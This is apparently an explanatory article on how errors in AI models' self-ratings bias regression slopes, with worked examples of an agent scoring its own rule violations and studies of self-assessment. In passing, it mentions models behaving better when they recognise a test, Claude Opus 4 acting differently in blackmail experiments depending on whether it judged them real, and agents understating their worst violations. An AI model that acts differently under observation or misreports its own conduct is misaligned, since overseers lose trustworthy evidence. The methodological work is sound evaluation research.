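# Measurement error in AI models' self-ratings: how it biases estimated relationships when the rating is the outcome and when it is the predictor

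## Self-ratings, slopes and reporting error

A self-rating is a number or a yes-or-no answer that an AI model gives about its own behaviour, output, belief or disposition. Safety evaluators test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for harmful or deceptive behaviour. Self-ratings appeal to them because asking a model a question costs almost nothing, whereas paying people to read thousands of pages of its work is slow and expensive. The evaluators then usually relate the answers to something else, such as a change in how developers trained the model or the harm its actions later caused.

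An AI model's self-rating, like a survey answer, can differ from the quantity it is supposed to measure. Statisticians call this difference measurement error, and Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, traces the study of it back to the 1880s. How the error affects an estimated relationship depends on whether the rating is the outcome or the predictor, and on whether the error is correlated with anything else in the data.

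Some self-ratings concern harmfulness. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) had models rate themselves on scales such as "harmless" to "harmful". Others concern a single action. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to score from 0 to 10 how correct a piece of code was, or how risky a step on a computer was. A model that gives its answer a 70% chance of being right is also rating its own output, and in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) compared such figures with how often the answers were right. Evaluators also ask models whether they think a situation is a test, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*,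 Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) put that question to 12 models about hundreds of transcripts, each the written record of one conversation or job.

### The slope of a regression

To relate two quantities, an evaluator will typically fit a regression, which in its simplest form is a straight line through a cloud of data points. The outcome is the variable that the regression tries to explain, and the predictor is the variable it uses to explain the outcome. The slope is the estimated change in the outcome for a one-unit change in the predictor. Under the standard method, least squares, it comes from a short formula:

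slope = covariance of predictor and outcome ÷ variance of predictor

The variance is the average squared difference between a variable and its mean. The covariance is the average product of two variables' differences from their means, so it is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Suppose four transcripts have the following rule-breaking scores and led to the following numbers of complaints. Both columns have a mean of 3.

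| Violation score | Complaints | Score minus 3 | Complaints minus 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

The products add up to 10, which makes the covariance 2.5. The squared distances of the violation scores (9, 1, 1 and 9) add up to 20, which makes their variance 5. The slope is 2.5 ÷ 5 = 0.5, or half a complaint more for each extra point of violation. (Many textbooks divide by one less than the number of cases. That changes the covariance and the variance by the same factor and leaves the slope alone.)

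Only the predictor's variance is in the formula's denominator. If we use complaints to explain violations in the same four transcripts, the covariance is still 2.5, but the denominator becomes the variance of the complaints, which is also 2.5, so the slope changes to 1. This asymmetry explains most of the difference between the effects of error in a predictor and error in an outcome.

### One agent and 1,000 transcripts

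Suppose a company runs an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks on its own with software tools. The company gives it written rules, such as not to share customers' data or issue refunds above a limit. The agent completes 1,000 jobs, half before a change in its training and half after, and each job leaves a transcript. At the end of each job, the agent rates from 0 to 10 how badly it broke the rules. The company also records how many user complaints each job led to.

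**Question A** is whether the training change lowers violations. The self-rating is the outcome, and the predictor equals 0 for the old training and 1 for the new, so the slope is the difference between the two groups' average self-ratings.

**Question B** is whether transcripts with higher self-rated violations lead to more complaints. Now the self-rating is the predictor and the number of complaints is the outcome.

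Because the example is invented, we can set the true values in advance. The real severity of the violations averages 5 under the old training and 4 under the new, so the correct slope for Question A is −1. (In the formula, the covariance is −0.25 and the variance of a variable split evenly between 0 and 1 is 0.25, so the ratio is −1.) The variance of real severity across all 1,000 transcripts is 4, so a typical transcript lies about 2 points from the mean. Each additional point of real severity adds half a complaint, whichever version of the agent did the job, so the correct slope for Question B is 0.5. An evaluator who has only the agent's ratings wants to recover −1 and 0.5.

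### True value, self-rating and reporting error

Three letters are enough to describe what can go wrong. T is the true value, the quantity that the self-rating is meant to report. R is the self-rating. The reporting error u is the difference between them:

u = R − T

If a violation's true severity is 6 and the agent rates it 4, u is −2. A positive u means the agent has overstated the severity. Thurow (2025), in *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel*, defines error the same way for earnings that people report in a survey, but takes the difference in logarithms.

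Random error, which economists call classical, is reporting error that is unrelated to the true value or to any other variable in the analysis. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an agent that rates the same transcript twice may answer 5 the first time and 7 the second. If this is the only error, the agent overstates mild violations as often as severe ones, and overstatement is equally common before and after the training change and in jobs with and without complaints. Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001) note in *Measurement error in survey data* that most discussions of measurement error start by assuming it is classical, but they report that this assumption fails quite often in surveys, where errors tend to be negatively correlated with true values.

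Systematic misreporting is reporting error that is related to T or to the predictor. The agent might understate its worst violations but rate mild ones roughly accurately, which makes u depend on T. The new training might teach the agent to describe the same conduct in milder terms, which makes u depend on the predictor in Question A.

Thurow lists several reasons why people misreport their pay, and they apply fairly well to language models' self-ratings. Respondents may lack the information and guess or round. They may misunderstand the question and correctly answer a different one, such as what they earned in a previous job. Or they may shade their answers towards what seems socially desirable. Guessing can produce close to random error, but shading will not, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to do it. Developers train language models heavily on what raters find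 acceptable, so it would be surprising if guessing were the models' only problem.

An error that is the same for every rating does much less harm. Michael and colleagues found that models' confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, and an agent could similarly rate all its violations 2 points too low. A uniform shift moves the mean by the same amount as each rating, so the distances from the mean and the slope do not change. Some authors also call this kind of error systematic. In a simulated example, *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) adds systematic error to a predictor and gets essentially the error-free slope, 0.49. That result does not apply to errors that grow or shrink with T.

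### What counts as the true value

Calculating R − T requires deciding what to treat as T, even for wages. Thurow had two figures for each worker, the worker's own survey answer and the employer's report to the German social security authorities, and acknowledges that either could contain errors. Thurow treats the employer's figure as the truth, in part because an employer who misreports risks a fine of up to €50,000. Much of the paper's work is making sure that both figures measure gross pay from the main job in the month before the interview.

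The error in a self-rating also depends on how the true score, T, is defined. In the 1,000-transcript example, let T be the average score that three human reviewers give after reading the whole transcript against the company's rules, on the agent's own scale from 0 to 10. Another evaluator might instead base T on the number of rules broken or the damage done. That would change every error u, even though the agent's ratings would stay the same. If reviewers count each trivial breach while the agent's ratings reflect only serious ones, the gap between them is hardly misreporting in the ordinary sense, but it still counts as error in the calculation.

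For behaviour, T can at least come from outside the model. Khullar and colleagues checked ratings of code against software tests, which a patch either passes or fails. For a set of 200 computer-use scenarios, they used risk scores that the researchers had assigned. Tests miss faults that nobody wrote a test for, and a risk score is an opinion, but neither depends on the self-rating. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which discusses language models as annotators of research data, treats a safety specialist's manual review as the true value.

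Vaugrante and colleagues made a more debatable choice. They measured "actual" harmfulness with an LLM judge, a language model that scores a model's behaviour or output. Each model answered 320 provocative prompts ten times, the judge scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only the worst of the ten counted. Using the worst answer is a reasonable way to measure what a model is capable of, but a model asked whether it is harmful may well describe its usual conduct. R can then fall below T even if the report is accurate. The judge's mistakes also enter T, and because u is calculated by subtracting T, they enter u with the opposite sign. The judge, GPT-4.1, came from the same family as the models it scored.

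When a model rates its confidence, T can be defined in two ways. Suppose a model gives an answer a 70% chance of being right, and the answer is right. T could be the result itself, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The Brier score uses this definition, averaging the squared gap between stated probability and result. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on this score. Under this definition, the reporting error in the example is −0.3, and it would have been +0.7 had the answer been wrong, so a 70% rating always contains some error. T could also be the rate at which the model succeeds on questions like this one. If that rate is 70%, the error is zero, but estimating the rate takes many answers.

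T is harder to establish when the rating reports a belief. Li and colleagues used 746 transcripts of known origin, 413 from evaluations and 333 from ordinary use. If T is the transcript's origin, u is easy to compute, but it measures how well a model spots tests. If T is what the model believes, knowing the origin is not enough to compute u. Li and colleagues write that evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, "has no well-defined ground truth", and that the honesty of the models' answers remains untested. The answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. GPT-5.4 labelled at most 5% of the transcripts from two benchmarks as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind the interaction, but more than 89% of the same transcripts when asked about their origin. It is hard to say which answer reports the model's belief, or whether it has a single belief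 to report.

The blackmail experiments in Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* had the same problem. Claude Opus 4 often stated whether it thought a scenario was real, and it behaved differently depending on what it said. But Anthropic cautions that it is very difficult to establish whether a model "truly believes" this, because its written reasoning may not match the process behind its output. Some researchers instead train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports a gap between the internal signal and what models say. Researchers could define T as the internal signal, but probes also make errors, and a model could have a signal that doesn't affect its behavior. When T can't be observed, the data contain only the sum T + u, so any statement about u alone is an assumption.

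### The rule of thumb

Many researchers remember a simple rule that noise in a predictor shrinks the slope towards zero, while noise in an outcome leaves the slope right on average and only widens the uncertainty around it. Hausman calls the first half the "Iron law of econometrics", because estimates so often come out smaller than expected. The statistician Andrew Gelman demonstrated both halves to a class with 1,000 simulated data points, and published the demonstration as *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024). The slope formula makes the rule plausible. In Question B, noise in the ratings inflates the variance in the denominator. In Question A, the ratings enter only the covariance, where noise unrelated to training averages out.

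If the rule always held for self-ratings, evaluators could take the answer to Question A at face value, given enough transcripts, and treat the answer to Question B as a lower bound on the real relationship.

But both results assume random error. Hausman points out that the result for predictors does not hold in general when the error is correlated with the true value or with the part of the outcome that the line leaves unexplained, although the slope often still shrinks. He also shows that the result for outcomes fails in the standard models for yes-or-no outcomes. For an outcome that a language model supplies, *Benchmark Illusion* sets the demanding condition that the errors be uncorrelated with the predictors, the true outcome and any unobserved confounder, meaning an unrecorded variable that influences both sides of the relationship. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*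 (2026) warns that errors related to the variables under study can bias an estimate in any direction and even reverse its sign.

A doctoral student in business raised a related doubt in the comments under Gelman's post. Researchers in that field often have only a proxy for the outcome they care about, and the student saw no reason why a proxy's error should behave like noise added to the true value. A self-rating is also a proxy, and an awkward one, because the same model commits the violation and reports it, and a single round of training can change both its behavior and its reporting.

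## Random error in the predictor and in the outcome

Suppose the company in the 1,000-transcript example also records how many minutes its staff spend correcting each job, and each point of real severity adds 2 minutes. Real severity, T, still has a variance of 4. The random error, u, in the agent's self-rating, R, has a variance of 1, so a typical rating is off by about one point.

### Noise in the predictor

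Call the minutes Y, and write Y = a + 2T + e, where a is a constant and e stands for everything else that takes up staff time. To find the slope of Y on R, start with the covariance:

cov(R, Y) = cov(T + u, a + 2T + e) = 2 × var(T) = 8

The constant drops out because it does not vary. The terms that involve u drop out because random error is unrelated to T and e, and e is unrelated to T by assumption. So the noise leaves the covariance alone, but it does enter the variance of the predictor:

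var(R) = var(T) + var(u) = 4 + 1 = 5

The slope is 8 ÷ 5 = 1.6 minutes per point, when the correct answer is 2. In general,

estimated slope = true slope × var(T) ÷ (var(T) + var(u))

Random error in the rating multiplies the true slope by the rating's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the true value, which is 0.8 here. Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation or regression dilution. Reliability does not depend on the outcome, so the slope for complaints shrinks in the same proportion, from 0.5 to 0.4. Collecting more transcripts would make the estimate of 1.6 more precise but would not remove the bias.

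The mean severity is 4.5, so a job that the agent rates 8.5 is rated 4 points above the mean. Some jobs get such a high rating partly because the error happened to be positive. If severity and error both follow bell curves, the average true severity of jobs rated 8.5 is only 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points above the mean. These jobs therefore take 6.4 extra minutes on average, and the regression slope is 6.4 / 4 = 1.6 minutes per point of rating.

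The right number for predicting staff time from future ratings by the same agent is 1.6, but the company needs 2 to estimate how much staff time it would save by reducing real severity by one point.

The "iron law" in Hausman's review comes from attenuation. Hausman cites a survey by the economist David Card of research on how much an extra year of schooling raises wages, where the estimates are often 25 to 33 percent too low. He adds that the bias grows when a researcher compares cases only within groups, because this usually removes more signal than noise. Suppose three quarters of the variance in severity lies between different kinds of job. If an evaluator compares only jobs of the same kind, var(T) falls to 1 while var(u) stays at 1, so the slope drops to 2 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1. A rating's reliability therefore depends on the data set, and an evaluator can't simply reuse an estimate of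 it from another study.

If the errors in several ratings of the same transcript are independent, averaging the ratings reduces the noise. Averaging five ratings lowers var(u) from 1 to 0.2 and raises the slope to 8 ÷ 4.2, or about 1.90. With ten ratings, the slope is about 1.95.

An evaluator who does not know the reliability can still put limits on the true slope. Hausman's method is to reverse the regression, using the minutes to explain the ratings, and then invert the slope. Suppose the variance of e is 20, which makes the variance of the minutes 16 + 20 = 36. The reversed slope is 8 ÷ 36, and its inverse is 4.5. In large samples the true slope lies between the two estimates, here 1.6 and 4.5. The lower limit divided by the upper one equals R² (the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains), so a weak relationship gives wide limits. If the rating error is correlated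 with e, there are no such limits.

### Noise in the outcome

In Question A, where the rating is the outcome and the training version is the predictor, the noise adds nothing to the covariance:

slope = (cov(training, T) + cov(training, u)) ÷ var(training) = (−0.25 + 0) ÷ 0.25 = −1

The noise increases the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from its long-run average. For a difference between two groups of 500, the standard error is the square root of 2 × (variance within each group) ÷ 500. Real severity has a total variance of 4. The difference between the groups accounts for 0.25 of this, leaving 3.75 within each group. With perfect ratings, the standard error is 0.122. Noise with a variance of 1 raises the within-group variance to 4.75 and the standard error to 0.138. The company could offset this increase by collecting about 27% more transcripts.

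| Variance of u | Reliability | Training effect (true value −1) | Its standard error | Minutes per point (true value 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −1 | 0.122 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −1 | 0.138 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.176 | 1.0 |

The training effect stays at −1 only when it is measured in points on the agent's own scale. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation within the groups to compare results from different scales. Noise increases that standard deviation, so the standardised effect shrinks from −0.52 with perfect ratings to −0.46 when var(u) is 1.

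Hausman shows that when the predictor and the outcome contain independent random errors, only the predictor's error biases the slope. If the staff also recorded their minutes with random error, the slope of minutes on ratings would stay at 1.6, but its standard error would be larger and the upper limit from the backwards regression would rise above 4.5.

### Controlling for a noisy self-rating

Evaluators often add a second predictor to a regression to hold it constant. Suppose longer jobs tend to involve worse violations, and the company wants to know whether length itself increases staff time. It regresses the minutes on job length (C) and the self-rating, which is meant to control for severity.

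Suppose severity and length are each rescaled to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.6. Each unit of severity adds 2 minutes and length adds nothing, so the true slopes are 2 and 0. The rating error has a variance of 0.25, which keeps the reliability at 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8.

With two predictors, least squares estimates each slope from the part of that predictor that the other one cannot account for. Length accounts for 0.6² = 0.36 of the variance in severity and leaves 0.64. It accounts for none of the noise, so all 0.25 of that remains. Noise therefore makes up 0.25 ÷ (0.64 + 0.25), or 28%, of what is left of the self-rating. The formulas in Pei, Pischke and Schwandt (2018), in *Poorly Measured Confounders Are More Useful on the Left*, then give both slopes:

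slope on the self-rating = 2 × (1 − 0.28) = 1.44

slope on length = 0 + 2 × 0.6 × 0.28 = 0.34

The slope on the self-rating is lower than the 1.6 it would be without length in the regression, because length accounts for some of the rating's signal but none of its noise. Length has no effect, yet it appears to add 0.34 minutes per unit. If the company had left severity out, length would have appeared to add 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 minutes per unit, so controlling for the noisy rating leaves 28% of severity's influence in the estimate for length. Similarly, if an evaluator compares a model's conduct in two settings while controlling for its stated belief about being tested, and the statement is a noisy measure of the belief, part of the belief's effect stays in the difference between the settings.

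Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice-cream sales and swimming-pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. Over 120 days, the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowers the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.40, lowers it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, they found a spurious relationship 92% of the time.

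Larger samples make such false findings more likely, because the leftover influence is real and a larger sample is more likely to detect it. In one of their cases, with 30,000 observations, correlations of only 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, a standard test gives a false positive 76% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Even with a reliability of 0.8, the rate is 25%. This matters for AI evaluations because another 10,000 transcripts are cheap to generate.

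Error in one predictor can also bias the slopes of predictors that are uncorrelated with it. Abel (2018), in *Classical Measurement Error with Several Regressors*, derives the general result for any number of predictors and calls this effect "weight shifting". Suppose the company adds the number of files attached to each job. This number has no effect on staff time and no correlation with severity, but its correlation with job length is 0.5. Its estimated slope is −0.26. The slope on length absorbs some of severity's effect, and the negative slope on file count then offsets the part of length that is unrelated to severity. Abel's interest in the subject came from corporate finance, where studies repeatedly find that a firm's cash flow affects its investment even after controlling for the ratio of its market value to the replacement cost of its capital. He attributes the finding to measurement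 error in that ratio.

Pei and colleagues recommend making the noisy variable the outcome instead of a predictor. If the company is worried that severity differs between long and short jobs, it can regress the self-rating on length. Random error in the rating then does not bias the slope, which is 0.6 on average. This regression shows whether severity could be distorting the estimate for length, but it does not provide the corrected estimate.

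### Correlations and Spearman's correction

A correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both variables. It therefore shrinks when either one is noisy, and it makes no difference which is the predictor. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction in 1904:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the self-ratings have a reliability of 0.8, a human reviewer's harm scores have a reliability of 0.9, and the correlation between them is 0.51. The correlation corrected for random error in both measures is 0.51 ÷ √(0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.60.

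The formula also implies a ceiling, because even a perfect rating cannot be expected to correlate with a noisy benchmark above the square root of the benchmark's reliability. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of LLM judges that score AI's work in different occupations, estimated this ceiling for its human benchmark. The researchers repeatedly split the human raters into two halves and compared the halves' average scores across 237 occupations. The median correlation was 0.049, which implies a reliability of 0.093 for the full set of raters and a ceiling of about 0.30. A judge that correlated at 0.25 with these scores would look poor but might be close to the best possible. The audit treats the ceiling as a rough guide because the calculation assumes random error and the reliability estimate is uncertain.

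That uncertainty can push a corrected correlation above 1, the maximum for a true correlation. For instance, an observed correlation of 0.70 with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7 becomes 1.08. Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, advises reporting such values as 1.0, and adds that corrected correlations are unsuitable for significance tests and do not replace precise measurement. They do help to show whether a correlation is low because the measures are noisy or because the variables are unrelated.

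### What repeated runs measure

To use any of these formulas an evaluator needs a reliability, and the obvious way to get one is to ask the model again. A language model's temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. At zero the model picks the most probable continuation each time, and at higher settings its answers vary between runs. If two ratings of the same transcript have independent errors, then

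reliability = 1 − var(difference between the two ratings) ÷ (2 × var(R))

In the example, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and var(R) is 5, so the formula correctly gives 1 − 2 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

*Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) applies this formula to occupation scores from two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, and estimates a reliability of 0.88. When the Haiku scores were used to predict wages, the slope was 0.080, which becomes 0.091 after dividing by 0.88. Another method, which uses one model's scores to correct the other's, gave 0.100. The study treats this as direct evidence of classical error. But the calculation assumes that the two models' errors are independent, and two models from the same company may well misjudge the same occupations in the same way, in which case the formula counts the shared error as part of the true value.

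This problem is worse with repeated runs of a single model. An agent that misunderstands a rule may underrate the same transcript every time. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) uses a panel of language models to rate how exposed jobs are to AI. It separates the error in a rating into a part that stays constant and parts that vary between runs, and states that repeating the ratings does not reduce the constant part.

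Suppose 0.75 of the error variance comes from mistakes that recur in every run and 0.25 from scatter, and both are unrelated to severity. One rating still gives a slope of 1.6. Averaging five ratings reduces the error variance to 0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 5 = 0.80, which raises the slope only to 1.67, compared with 1.90 if all the error were scatter. However many ratings are averaged, the slope won't exceed 1.68. An evaluator who calculated the reliability from repeated runs would get 0.95 instead of 0.8, and the "corrected" slope would also be 1.68.

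These proportions are realistic for LLM judges. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven open-weight models judge whether answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7, and compared the verdicts with human labels. On the benchmark subset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, repeated judgments of the same item had a correlation between 0.50 and 0.93 among items with the same true label. If that correlation is ρ, then k runs carry as much information as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent runs, so ten runs were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The models had at most 32 billion parameters and gave yes-or-no verdicts on other systems' answers. Self-ratings on a scale from 0 to 10 may vary more between runs.

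Essay scores show a similar pattern. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Scatter between runs made up 7.8% of the variance in scores. Another 14.3% came from particular judges persistently scoring particular essays higher or lower than the other judges did. Differences in the judges' overall strictness added 16.7%, though strictness that is uniform across essays would not change a slope estimated from one judge's scores. The method counts mistakes that all 12 judges share as real differences between essays, so the true share of persistent error is probably higher.

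The amount of scatter also depends on the temperature, which the evaluator chooses. Sunkavalli found that the temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variation between runs, depending on the model. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether a model refuses harmful requests, a single run agreed with the result of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. An evaluator can therefore raise the apparent reliability of a self-rating close to 1 by lowering the temperature, without making the rating more accurate. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes that the setting with the most consistent answers may be the least representative of ordinary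 use.

Rewording the question helps expose some of the persistent error. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends testing a model with reworded prompts as well as repeated runs, and notes that answers can vary even at temperature 0 because of hardware rounding or unannounced model updates. Wording clearly affects self-ratings, given how much it changed GPT-5.4's answers about whether transcripts came from evaluations. But if a model makes the same mistake under every wording, only a measure from outside the model will reveal it.

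### Curves, tails and the ends of the scale

The result for outcomes applies to averages, but safety evaluators often care more about extremes. Suppose a new training method leaves average severity at 5 but makes the agent more consistent, cutting the standard deviation of severity from 2 to 1. If severity is normally distributed, its 95th percentile falls by 1.64 points. If the ratings add normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, their 95th percentile falls by only 1.35 points. Hausman describes this bias in quantile regression, which estimates effects on percentiles instead of on the mean. Noise in the outcome pulls each estimate towards the effect on the median, which is zero in this example. Noise also inflates counts of severe cases. If severity has a mean of 4.5 and a variance of 4, about 4% of jobs have a true severity above 8, but about 6% have ratings above 8.

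Errors in the outcome can also bias other non-linear models. Hausman reports that in the standard models for yes-or-no outcomes, misclassifying as few as 2% of cases can produce a significant bias even in large samples. Models of how long something lasts, such as how many steps an agent takes before its first violation, usually give slopes too close to zero when the durations contain errors.

When the noisy rating is the predictor, random error weakens a curved relationship and also distorts its shape. If staff time rises with the square of severity, and severity and error are both normally distributed, a reliability of 0.8 shrinks the coefficient on the squared term to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of its true value. If complaints begin only above a severity of 7, noisy ratings make the sharp threshold look like a gradual rise. Dividing the estimate by the reliability no longer corrects it exactly. *Identifying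 Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) uses that correction in a non-linear model, but describes it as a first-order approximation and warns that it may overcorrect when the relationship is more strongly curved.

The rule can fail even in a plain linear regression if the scale has a floor or ceiling. Suppose the agent's judgment is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low, but it cannot give a rating below 0. A job with a true severity of 1 gets a 0 or a 2, which averages 1. A job with no violation gets a 0 or a 1, which averages 0.5. If the new training reduces true severity from 1 to 0 in every job, the average self-rating falls by only half a point, so random mistakes halve the estimated effect. Most transcripts in a safety evaluation may contain no violation, and errors on those transcripts can only raise the rating. The average reporting error is then positive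 for the mildest cases and, if the scale has a ceiling, negative for the worst.

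## Compressed and calibrated ratings

Even in the middle of the scale, an agent may overrate mild violations and underrate severe ones if it avoids extreme ratings or stays near a typical rating when unsure. Suppose it gives jobs with a severity of 2 an average rating of 3, and jobs with a severity of 6 an average rating of 5. The ratings are compressed because a 4-point gap in severity becomes a 2-point gap in ratings.

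A straight line can describe this kind of error:

R = a + dT + e

Here a is a constant, e is random error, and d is how many points the average rating rises for each extra point of true severity. In the example, a is 2 and d is 0.5. If a were 0 and d were 1, the error would be purely random. When d is below 1, the reporting error u = a + (d − 1)T + e falls as severity rises. Training, job length and complaints affect the error only through severity.

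### How compression changes each slope

When the rating is the outcome, compression multiplies the slope by d:

slope = cov(training, a + dT + e) ÷ var(training) = d × (−1) = −0.5

The company would see only half the improvement from its new training, however many transcripts it collected. If e is zero, compression also halves the standard deviation within each group, so the standardised effect stays at −0.52, the same as with perfect ratings. Noise shrinks the standardised effect but leaves the difference in means unchanged.

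When the rating is the predictor, its covariance with the outcome is the true slope × d × var(T), and its variance is d² × var(T) + var(e). Therefore

estimated slope = true slope × d var(T) ÷ (d² var(T) + var(e))

Compression can make the estimated slope too large because d is squared only in the denominator. In the following table, d is 0.5 and var(T) is 1. The last two columns give the estimated slope as a multiple of the true slope.

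| Variance of e | Reliability | Rating as outcome | Rating as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

With little noise, a job rated one point higher is almost two points more severe, so the extra staff time per rating point is almost twice the extra time per point of severity. More noise lowers the estimated slope. The effects of compression and noise cancel when var(e) = d(1 − d) × var(T). In the company's data, var(T) is 4, so they cancel at a noise variance of 1. The estimate is then exactly 2 minutes per point, compared with 1.6 for the same amount of noise without compression.

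A slope estimated from self-ratings is therefore not a safe lower bound on the true slope. *A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology* gives the same warning for studies of diet, where error that depends on the true intake can bias a slope towards zero or away from it. Dividing the slope by the reliability doesn't correct the bias, since in every row of the table the result is 1/d = 2 times the true slope.

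In each row, the product of the last two columns equals the reliability, whatever the value of d. Rescaling a rating can move the bias between its use as an outcome and its use as a predictor, but only a more reliable rating can remove the bias from both.

### Ratings that are best guesses

Compression can be a sensible response to uncertainty. Suppose the agent's impression of how badly it broke the rules equals the true severity plus random noise, with a reliability of 0.6. Average severity is 4.5. With the same bell curves as before, jobs that leave an impression of 9.5, 5 points above the mean, have a true severity that is on average only 0.6 × 5 = 3 points above it. To minimize its expected error, the agent should answer 7.5.

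If the agent shrinks all its impressions in this way, its ratings are calibrated, which means that each rating equals the average true severity of the jobs that receive it. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, Hyslop and Imbens (2001) worked out how such ratings affect a regression. In the working-paper version (2000), they suggest that people who know they are unsure of a value may answer "what is the value?" as if they had been asked "what is your best estimate?"

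The rule of thumb is then reversed. If R is the best prediction of T, then T = R + v, where v is the part of the severity that the agent could not predict. This part is unrelated to R, because otherwise the agent could have used the relationship to improve its prediction. So cov(R, T) = var(R), and the slope of staff minutes on ratings is

2 × cov(R, T) ÷ var(R) = 2

There is no attenuation when the rating is the predictor, because jobs rated 7 are on average exactly one point more severe than jobs rated 6, even though many individual ratings are wrong. If the rating is instead the outcome, the estimated difference in severity is only 0.6 of the true difference, as long as the agent did not take into account the variable that produced the difference when it predicted severity.

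| | True slope | Raw impression | Shrunk impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training effect | −1 | −1 | −0.6 |
| Minutes per point | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Complaints per point | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Both columns of estimates come from the same agent with the same knowledge. An agent could also shrink its impressions only part of the way, say by a factor of 0.8, which would give a training effect of −0.8 and a slope of 1.5 minutes. So whether a rating biases a slope depends partly on how the agent interprets the question. A prompt asking for a "best estimate" could produce a different slope from one asking for a first impression.

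Using a second rating to correct for error can introduce bias. Suppose the agent rates each job twice, from two independent impressions, and shrinks both ratings. The correlation between the ratings is 0.6, and an evaluator who mistook the error for random would divide a correct slope of 2 by 0.6 and report 3.3. Economists often use a second measure as an instrument, a variable that isolates the part of a predictor free of random error. Doing that here also gives 3.3. Hyslop and Imbens warn in the working paper that instruments can introduce bias when the reported values are best predictions.

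The statistician Joseph Berkson described a related case in his 1950 article *Are There Two Regressions?*. In some experiments, the researcher fixes the recorded value and the true value varies around it. For example, a technician sets an oven to 200 degrees, but the actual temperature is sometimes 197 and sometimes 203. Berkson showed that this kind of error does not bias the fitted line. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* gives an example from research on workplace hazards, where researchers assign everyone in a group the same exposure and the true exposures vary around it. An agent would make this kind of error if it recognised the type of job but not what went wrong in it, and always reported the average severity for that type.

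### What the rating has to take into account

These results depend on what information the agent used in its rating. Suppose the company adds job length to the regression of staff minutes on the calibrated rating. In the earlier example, the true slopes were 2 for severity and 0 for length. With those figures, if the agent ignored length in its ratings, the estimated slopes are 1.63 for the rating and 0.61 for length. When two jobs have the same rating, the longer one is on average more severe, so the slope for length includes part of the effect of severity. If the agent had used length in its prediction, the estimated slopes would be 2 and 0.

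Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro (2008), in *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses*, faced this problem with real data. They used a survey that asked 11,616 older Americans about hypothetical gambles, such as whether they would take a job with an even chance of doubling their lifetime income or cutting it by a third. They calculated each person's expected risk tolerance from the answers, which makes the measure calibrated by construction. They then used this measure, along with sex, education and other variables, to explain the share of a household's financial wealth held in stocks.

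In an ordinary regression that included this measure, households where a man handled the finances held 2.3 percentage points more in stocks. Correcting for what the measure missed reduced the gap to 1.4 points. Building the other variables into the prediction of risk tolerance reduced it from 2.3 to 1.8 points. Kimball and colleagues show that the ordinary regression needs no correction if it has no other predictors, if its other predictors are uncorrelated with true risk tolerance, or if the measure is perfect.

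Calibration is also specific to a set of cases. Suppose an evaluator keeps only jobs of one kind, where severity has a variance of 1 instead of 4, and the agent shrinks its impressions by the same factor as before. The ratings are then too spread out, and the slope falls from 2 minutes to 0.91. A model whose ratings are calibrated on a benchmark full of harmful requests may not be calibrated in ordinary use, where serious violations are rarer.

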